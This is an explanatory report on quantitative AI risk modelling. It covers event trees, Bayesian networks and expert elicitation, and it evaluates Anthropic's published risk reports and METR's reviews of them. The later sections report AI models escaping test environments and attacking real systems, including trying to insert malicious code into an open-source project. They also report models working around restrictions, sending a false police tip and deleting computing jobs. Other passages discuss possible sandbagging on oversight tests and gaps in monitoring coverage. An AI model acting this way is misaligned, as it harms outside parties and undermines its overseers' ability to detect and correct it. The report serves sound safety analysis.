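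The 10% is still a guess, because the error rates that Ord and colleagues collect don't measure how often a model leaves out a route. They divide possible flaws into theory, model and calculation, and a missing route is a flaw in the model. Most of the errors behind their rates are slips in calculation, many of them harmless. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, though papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results, and audits of spreadsheets in real use have found error rates of around 88%.

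When a risk estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point while accepting that, in general, a flaw in an estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. The company's 0.005 is not as extreme as their examples, but the same asymmetry applies, because correcting a flaw could lower the estimate by 0.005 at most and could raise it by much more.

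No argument can rule out its own flaws, but an independent second argument helps. Suppose another team builds its own tree without seeing the original and finds no new route. If that team had a 90% chance of spotting an omission, the chance that one remains falls from 10% to about 1%, and the estimate falls from 0.0145 to 0.006. If the team worked from the same cascade map and had only a 30% chance of spotting an omission, the estimate falls only to 0.012.

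### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree needs a single number for the share of problems that the company's checks miss, so it can't easily represent the company's uncertainty about that number. A Bayesian network can include this uncertainty. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. When new evidence arrives, the company can update the probabilities of all the items it affects.

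In the company's network, one item might be "the checks share the agent's weakness", with a probability of 20%. An arrow runs from it to "the checks miss a harmful change", which has a probability of 80% if the weakness is shared and 10% if it isn't. If an auditor then plants one harmful setting and the checks miss it, the network can be updated. Before the test, the probability of a shared weakness and a miss was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of a miss without a shared weakness was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that the weakness is shared is now 0.16 / 0.24, or two-thirds, and the estimate for long halts rises from 0.012 to 0.028 a year.

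However, an item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so the company couldn't directly draw how resent payments slow the banks' replies and cause more resends. It would have to represent that loop as a series of time steps.

Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for modelling AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses scenario-based estimation, which starts with a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal gang using AI to attack small companies. It then multiplies the frequency of attempts, their chance of success and the harm from each success. The other proposal, from an earlier paper led by Jackson, uses a Bayesian network of attackers, defences and AI capabilities to estimate whether the overall risk has crossed a threshold at which a government should act, for instance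 by ordering an audit or a pause.

Both proposals use Bayesian networks, since the scenario modellers store each scenario as one. They differ mainly in purpose. A detailed scenario shows which step a defender should make harder, while a network of the whole system is better suited to deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, because its designers can include defences that apply to many attacks. People behind both proposals wrote the comparison, and they don't recommend one over the other.

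The comparison draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They increasingly agreed that the field should expect to use many models rather than look for a single best one. Weather forecasters already average the output of several models. Even if two models give different estimates of the total damage, both may rank one safeguard above another, and a decision-maker may need only that ranking.

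However, participants doubted that more detail makes a model more accurate when the data are poor. They added that a model covering only a handful of scenarios tends to underestimate the total risk. Its result is closer to a lower bound, which is useful for comparing safeguards but a poor basis for declaring a system safe. The payments company's tree has this limitation too, because it includes only one way for payments to stop.

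### SaferAI's study of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Most people who estimate AI risks can't run 50,000 trials like the invented payments company, so they have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgements as probabilities, with measures to limit bias. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, and argues that AI modellers need it even more because many AI risks have no precedent.

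SaferAI, the research organisation behind the scenario method, has used it in a full study. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. For each one, they first estimated the annual damage without AI. Their example of ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and lock up a company's data and demand money, uses these figures:

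10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into the network and gaining administrator privileges. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

They then estimated how much AI would change each figure. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. A typical question was how likely a gang would be to complete a given step if it had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The answers link test scores to damage, so someone can look up a new model's score and read off an estimate.

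The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They did this for ten figures at each of five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

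Consulting human experts on all nine models was too expensive, so they estimated only the ransomware attacks on small companies. For the rest, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine models, AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The expected damage from phishing by amateurs rose most, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the victims. In some models AI mostly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

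Expected damage fell in the other two models, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often replaced the original estimates, which had long upper tails, with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowered the average even when the best guess hardly moved, so at least part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

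The ranges are very wide. For ransomware attacks on small companies with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 5th-to-95th percentile range runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The human experts' estimates for the same attacks had a heavier tail, and their increases over the figure without AI were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' increases. Simulated and human experts mostly agreed on probabilities, differing by under 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower.

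The human answers were not all reliable either. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Some experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave ranges hardly wider than the others', though wider ranges might be expected. The sample was also small and not very random, since it consisted of nine people who accepted an invitation.

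The study has a more basic limitation for assessing tail risk. The range up to $1.75 billion reflects uncertainty about the *average* annual damage, so its upper end is a high estimate of that average, not the cost of a one-in-20 bad year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which people find hard to account for when estimating an average. They suggest modelling the tail separately and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

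GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, describes a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. They estimated the chance that at least one worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. The hardest step is finding flaws that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI had made this step widely achievable. Like a stress test, the survey doesn't estimate how likely that assumption is to hold.

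Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models hold defences constant while attackers improve, and nobody has checked the models against real incidents. AI systems have also advanced well beyond those of late 2025.

### Do such numbers inform, or give false confidence?

SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers mainly by pointing to the history of nuclear safety. Before the 1970s, American regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. By 1966 experts had realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through them, so regulators needed to show that meltdowns were very unlikely. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was the first large study to use event trees to estimate that likelihood. Critics attacked its figures, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected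 its findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with faults of that kind.

This is good evidence that an analysis with disputed numbers can still draw attention to the right problem. But it is one case, chosen by supporters of the method, and it supports the study's ranking of causes, not its probabilities.

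A reactor may be a poor comparison for AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Engineers can do this for pumps and valves, but an AI system that works on open-ended tasks can fail in ways nobody thought to list, and its wrong answers may look right.

The payments company is somewhere between the two. It can list all 1,000 settings, but nobody can list every reason its agent might choose a harmful one. The tree doesn't require that list of reasons, since the 50,000 random trials count harmful choices whatever their cause. The tree would miss harm that doesn't pass through a setting, such as the agent using its login to delete a bank's records.

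Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's post, doubts that breaking the problem into steps helps. Fabien would describe the new AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do. Experts can then allow for effects that a chain of multiplications leaves out, such as more people attempting attacks as they become more profitable, or companies and governments spending more on defence if losses become very large. Fabien argues that experts who agree on every step but disagree on the total must disagree with the model itself, so asking them only about the steps "hides the massive uncertainty" in a structure that the organisers chose.

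SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and cites older research in which such questions led to better estimates. Two people who give different totals may also be imagining different attacks, and a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. But SaferAI concedes that errors in combining the steps might cancel out the benefit. It also says it assumed independence partly because estimating the links would give the experts even more to do. It would like to try both methods and compare them.

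That seems the right answer, and the payments company can do it with little effort. Before showing its engineers the tree, it could ask each of them how often they expect payments to stop at all 40 banks for more than a day. If most say once in 20 years and the tree gives once in 200 years, either the engineers are worrying about a route that the tree omits or they have overlooked a safeguard. The company should find out which before it uses either number.

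Critics are right that "0.005" looks more exact than it is. A band avoids this if it is wide enough. A band of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would be too narrow here, because the simulation's 90% range extends beyond both ends. Supporters of numbers add that a band with written assumptions is easier to challenge than a phrase like "low risk", and harder to reinterpret later. For example, an engineer could object that the 2% assumes evenly spread mistakes, and show from the logs that 10% of the agent's changes involve shared settings. If its mistakes follow the same pattern, the estimate rises fivefold to 0.025.

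This defence works only if the challenger can see the logs. It also doesn't help when the tree leaves out a route, because there is no figure to dispute. Publishing the assumptions makes the known part of the estimate easier to correct, but readers may wrongly conclude that the whole estimate is sound.

Comparisons within the tree are more reliable than its total. Checks that share the agent's weakness make a long halt eight times as frequent, and losing the manual fallback makes it three times as frequent. Both ratios stay the same whether the agent makes a harmful change once in 10,000 times or once in 1,000. If the company's figures for those two steps are about right, it can be fairly confident that independent checks matter more than the fallback, even though it has little idea whether to expect a long halt once in 200 years or once in 20.

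The payments company can also rely less on probabilities for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. The company could remove the agent's permission to change the 20 shared settings and leave those changes to its engineers. If the block has no exceptions, the 2% in the tree would fall to zero, and only the routes missing from the tree would remain.

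## How have published assessments by AI developers held up?

Most companies keep their risk assessments private, so outsiders seldom learn how accurate they were. Anthropic has published several assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own models since October 2025, and readers can compare them with later evidence. The assessments include a pilot report on sabotage and two much broader Risk Reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed all or part of each of the three.

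| | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
| Threats | Sabotage by the model | Sabotage, automated research, existing and novel chemical or biological weapons | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons |
| Rating for sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
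| What METR reviewed | The whole report | The section on automated research | The section on misalignment |

No catastrophe has followed any of the published assessments, but that is very weak evidence that their ratings were right, just as a decade without a blackout was weak evidence that the power grid controller was safe. The claims that support a rating are easier to check than the rating itself. If an assessment assumes that a filter is running or that a monitor would notice trouble, someone may find out within months that the assumption was false, as has happened to Anthropic more than once.

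### The pilot report on sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. The report covers only sabotage, defined as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm that people deliberately cause with a model, as well as lesser faults such as flattery.

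The case for a low rating had three main supports:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On such tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

In one test of the second claim, Opus 4 had a harmless main task and a harmful side task it was supposed to hide. With written reasoning switched on, it couldn't keep the side task out of that reasoning. Anthropic admitted it wasn't highly confident that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability.

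The report then examined nine pathways to harm, such as weakening safety research or influencing decisions in a major government. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to damage its developer, which was also the pathway furthest from a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it didn't think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on a figure.

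The pilot report's claim about unreliability went out of date fastest. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The pilot report had warned that weakening any one of its supporting claims could raise the risk substantially. Even when it was published, it didn't cover two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The claim was probably true of Opus 4, but a customer who relied on it a few months later would have been using a description of an old model.

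### Four ratings in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the new version involves publishing Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. It gave each threat a verbal rating:

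| Threat | Concern | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very fast AI-driven research upsets the balance of power, or serves an AI's dangerous goals | Very low |
| Existing types of chemical or biological weapon | People with few resources obtain them with a model's help | Very low but not negligible |
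| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups make something far worse than past catastrophes | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The evidence for the sabotage rating took broadly the same form as in the pilot, combining experience with earlier models, tests of the new model's behaviour and abilities, and internal monitoring. For each risk, Anthropic also considered both how much Anthropic added to the risk from other developers and how large the risk would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The difference matters because a company can truthfully call its own contribution small when all its competitors are doing the same thing.

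METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the rating for automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and poor framing, and had found in its own research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had argued mainly that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, when AI could speed research up a great deal, and dangerously, well before it automated all of it.

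METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the February report, and readers in February had little other evidence.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the public report doesn't adequately support its rating, even allowing for the revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR wrote this second version of the review to account for those revisions.

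### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

METR's criticism concerned evidence that Anthropic had presented. The February report's worst error concerned something that Anthropic had left out.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. In February it listed them among the main safeguards behind its rating for existing types of weapon. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so there was no list of suspicious conversations to review.

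After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Sonnet 5 could still have failed to recognise some misuse.

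Anthropic has revised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, explaining that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". More importantly, it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed.

The red team's work on the classifiers could not have revealed this gap. Bug bounties and red-teaming measure how well a filter works on the traffic that passes through it, not how much traffic goes around it. Traffic that goes around the filter matters more as the filter improves, so an excellent test result for a safeguard is a reason to look harder for routes around it. As an illustration with hypothetical figures, if the payments company's checks miss 10% of harmful changes, and 1% of changes go through an emergency tool that skips the checks, the share of harmful changes that get through rises only from 10% to 10.9%.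 If the company improved its checks until they missed just 0.1%, the same tool would raise the share to 1.1%, or 11 times as much.

### The August breakdown of expected harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic addressed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in place of sabotage and presented its argument as a sum of expected harms.

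Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The risk is then the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after safeguards. In words, the sum is:

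total risk = natural misalignment through covered pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + engineered misalignment

Misalignment is natural if nobody introduced it on purpose and engineered if a person or an AI did. The covered pathways are eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined individually, and they fall roughly into four groups: weakening safety research, influencing future models, operating outside the company's control, and doing harm inside other AI developers or governments.

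Anthropic then splits the first term again:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of situations, so testing ought to reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown terms count only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. Each of the three terms is a product:

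term = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The body of the argument is a series of claims about these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has already seen it | Low expected harm | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
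| Unknown, context-dependent | Combined with the next factor | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely to prevent catastrophe |

A critique by thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the breakdown an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the parts. That is fair, but the breakdown still shows where the argument is weakest. For known misalignment, the probability is already close to 1, so the argument depends entirely on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For pervasive misalignment, it depends almost entirely on the probability being low, because Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to help.

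thezvi doubts even that, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has by definition got past Anthropic's detection. The third factor has to be conditional on the first, just as the payments company's recovery drills have to use faults that its checks have already missed.

Several of Anthropic's claims also depend on its first, which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that those other claims would fail if the models had such abilities. Clean test results and an absence of monitoring alerts would also be much weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do poorly in tests of these abilities, but a model that had them might also do poorly on purpose.

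Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient for the pathways it didn't examine. thezvi objects that Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with them, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about how it would handle an unexpected ninth. A fair test would use threats Anthropic hadn't prepared for. The classifier gap was one such test, though in a different part of the report, and the February assessment failed it.

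Anthropic calls the risk from engineered misalignment low. As thezvi points out, the total risk therefore can't be *very* low, because it is at least as large as any of its parts.

In February, Anthropic's description of sabotage included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August definition excludes honest mistakes, according to thezvi, who thinks the exclusion hides much of the danger. This definition would exclude the payday failure, which begins with an honest mistake. The provider's low rating for misalignment risk covers neither honest errors nor losses as small as £80 million, so it could falsely reassure the payments company.

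### Models under test that reached real systems

Some of the best evidence about these claims came from accidents in the summer of 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. thezvi says most of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do, and that the harm included damage to OpenAI's own training process. OpenAI later disclosed two more cases of models escaping their tests.

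The news led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems mentioned earlier in connection with red-teaming. It has notified everyone affected. Anthropic dates the fourth case to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February Risk Report. One of the most relevant pieces of evidence for the sabotage rating therefore already existed when Anthropic published the report, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

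The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 was the most serious of the episodes. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. The models took 19 distinct actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute described "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

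Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. They therefore count as known misalignment in the August breakdown, a category whose expected harm Anthropic calls low. The incidents don't refute that claim, since none of them came close to a catastrophe, but they show that known faults can cause harm outside the laboratory when an ordinary safeguard, such as the isolation of a test environment, fails.

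Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating, but it raised the rating because it was less certain. It hadn't yet read the transcripts of the institute's test. The incidents came to light after the report's 15 July cut-off, so Anthropic would have left them out if it had applied the report's scope strictly.

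Anthropic was right to raise the rating, because the incidents made it more likely that its argument had a flaw of the kind Ord and colleagues warn about. The change "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to an instance of Mythos 5 that Anthropic used to review the draft against internal documents.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.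 Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The false tip did little damage, but the delay is directly relevant to the risk ratings because Anthropic's argument that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe depends partly on noticing bad behaviour in time.

### When silence counts as evidence

Critics of the August report mainly object that it takes the absence of reported problems as evidence that there are none. Many of its claims have the form "if this were happening, we would probably have seen it". This reasoning works when an observer would be likely to notice the problem, but otherwise seeing nothing is weak evidence that the problem is absent.

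The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much traffic Anthropic's monitors cover. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, coverage ranged from 100% of some internal traffic to a small fraction of a percent of the rest, and the cybersecurity incidents happened in a category where the monitor sampled 0.2%. At that rate, a single harmful transcript has a 1-in-500 chance of being sampled. Even with 100 such transcripts, the monitor would have only an 18% chance of sampling at least one.

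Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic initially saw a 10% chance that a model was misbehaving in some such way. If its monitor had a 90% chance of catching the problem and raised no alert, that probability would fall to about 1%. If the monitor had only an 18% chance of catching it, the probability would fall to about 8%. A lack of alerts can therefore range from strong evidence to almost none, depending on the part of the company being monitored.

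Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one of them. This argument is stronger for plans that need more attempts. It is weak for harm from a single action, and it doesn't apply to activity that nobody records. The August report describes an agent outside the monitoring system that deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic learned about the agent from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no record. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

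A model's good behaviour can also be less informative when it suspects it is being tested, as with the sandbox tests. thezvi thinks this could undermine Anthropic's assessments quite a lot, and even more if the model were dangerously misaligned.

### Does "low" mean anything?

None of the three reports attaches a probability to its ratings. The February report does give a rough size for the harm. Anthropic was concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more (for illustration, from 2% to at least 3%). But a reader still can't tell whether "very low" means a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-100,000 chance of such sabotage.

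The ambiguity grows when someone multiplies the words together. For example, Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from it. One reader might take these to mean a 1-in-20 chance and 40% of the harm getting through, which multiply to 1 in 50. Another might take them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 25%, which multiply to 1 in 4,000. These results differ by a factor of 80, and readers can't tell from the wording which is closer to what Anthropic meant. They also can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" in August meant that the risk had doubled or had grown a hundredfold.

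In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body gave it as "very low". This may have been a simple slip, but the difference between the same two labels was the main news in the Risk Report two months later. A proofreader would have caught the mismatch more easily if the risk had been given as a number, such as 1 in 1,000 in one place and 1 in 100 in the other.

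The pilot team couldn't agree on a number, and publishing one that none of them believed would have been misleading. But they could have published a range or their separate estimates, which would have let later readers see how far the estimate moved.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since May 2026 it has applied to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give such groups significant help but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that the new wording describes the danger better, which may well be true. But the February and August findings on novel weapons aren't directly comparable, because they use different thresholds.

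### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report on their models one at a time. OpenAI's system cards compare a model's abilities, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and measures its models against the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents also describe tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader. They also cover internal models, contractors' access and monitoring across the company, and they end with a rating of the remaining risk. The safety cases that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 are closer to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

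It is easier to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold than whether a risk is "low", because outsiders can run similar tests on the model. But as Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability is only a source of risk. A capability test would not have revealed that a company's classifiers were off.

The Next Web noted in August that no rival of Anthropic had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed its models' escapes, but no similar account of gaps in its filters had appeared. The lack of such accounts doesn't show that other developers' filters were working. Anthropic said it published its own faults partly because it hoped others would look for the same ones.

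### Credit for the corrections

Readers know about most of these errors only because Anthropic disclosed them. thezvi was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but now thinks they are valuable because they contain alarming information that the company didn't have to release. The security commentary calls the ratings the least interesting part of the August report and the incident descriptions the most useful, because they are specific enough to disprove.

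In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic made a small correction, clarifying that red-teamers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. Anyone who had understood the original to mean that the whole system was tested would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic still decides what to disclose. A 24-minute review by Mythos 5, a model Anthropic trained, found that one section of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without reworking the section. It deserves credit for publishing the review, but its own model is a poor substitute for an outside auditor, as noted in the review.

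Outside review has been limited. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report, but it hadn't done so when the August report came out. METR did review the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR expects different terms in future. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak reasoning in it, but would have had no way to discover in February that the classifiers were off.

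A customer can mistake candour for incompetence. If the payments company compared two providers by counting the failures each had published, it would favour the one that published the fewest. It would do better to ask both the same specific questions, such as which traffic their classifiers don't cover, how they know, and who outside the provider has checked.

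## When is the remaining risk low enough to deploy?

The payments company used its event tree to estimate that a long halt at all 40 banks would happen once in 200 years. To decide whether to deploy, the company needs to compare this estimate with a limit, which it should set before anyone sees the estimate. Suppose the board, after talking to the banks, chose a limit of once in 1,000 years. (This limit and all the company's other figures are illustrative.) The estimated frequency would then be five times the limit.

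### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate exactly at the limit would have about an even chance of being too low, so the board also needs a margin for uncertainty. It could require at least 95% of the simulated results to fall within the limit. At present only about 10% do. The board can also write down in advance what it will do in each case:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Within the limit, with the margin | Deploy |
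| Over the limit or short of the margin, but a smaller launch can't cause the worst outcome | Restrict |
| Over the limit, and no restriction would contain the harm | Delay |
| Over the limit after launch, and no safeguard or restriction brings it back | Withdraw |

The last decision is available only if the company has a working exit plan.

The company has two promising safeguards. A new check that uses its own data and a different model could cut the share of harmful changes that get through from 10% to 2%. A separate login for the restore tool and more trained engineers could cut the share of halts that last more than a day from 25% to 5%.

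| Measures | Long halts | Simulated results within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 200 years | 10% |
| New check only | Once in 1,000 years | 50% |
| Faster recovery only | Once in 1,000 years | 50% |
| Both | Once in 5,000 years | 90% |
| Both, and logs confirm that 2% of harmful changes reach shared systems | Once in 5,000 years | 96% |

*All figures are illustrative. The new figures are assumed to be as uncertain as the old ones.*

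The last row passes because reading the logs removes the largest source of doubt, although it doesn't make the agent any safer. The company could also find in the logs that the risk is higher. If the true share were 10%, the estimate would return to once in 1,000 years and the company would not pass.

The company allows for 0.01 long halts a year from a route missing from the tree, which is already ten times the limit. The new check might do nothing about a route that nobody has thought of, but faster recovery should help whatever the cause. If faster recovery cuts long halts caused by such a route from one in ten years to one in 50, and a second team's tree lowers the chance of an omission from 10% to 1%, the total is about 0.0004 a year, or once in 2,500 years. The company should therefore build faster recovery first.

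Until both safeguards work, the company can launch on a small scale. The agent gets a login with access to only four banks' settings and none of the 20 shared ones. For the other banks, and for all 40 on paydays, it proposes changes and engineers make them. These restrictions should stay until the safeguards pass their tests, however well the first months go. In six months the agent would make about 5,000 changes for its four banks. At the estimated rate of 1 harmful change in 10,000, it would probably make none, so six months without one would be little evidence about the tail risk.

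### Precedents for a limit

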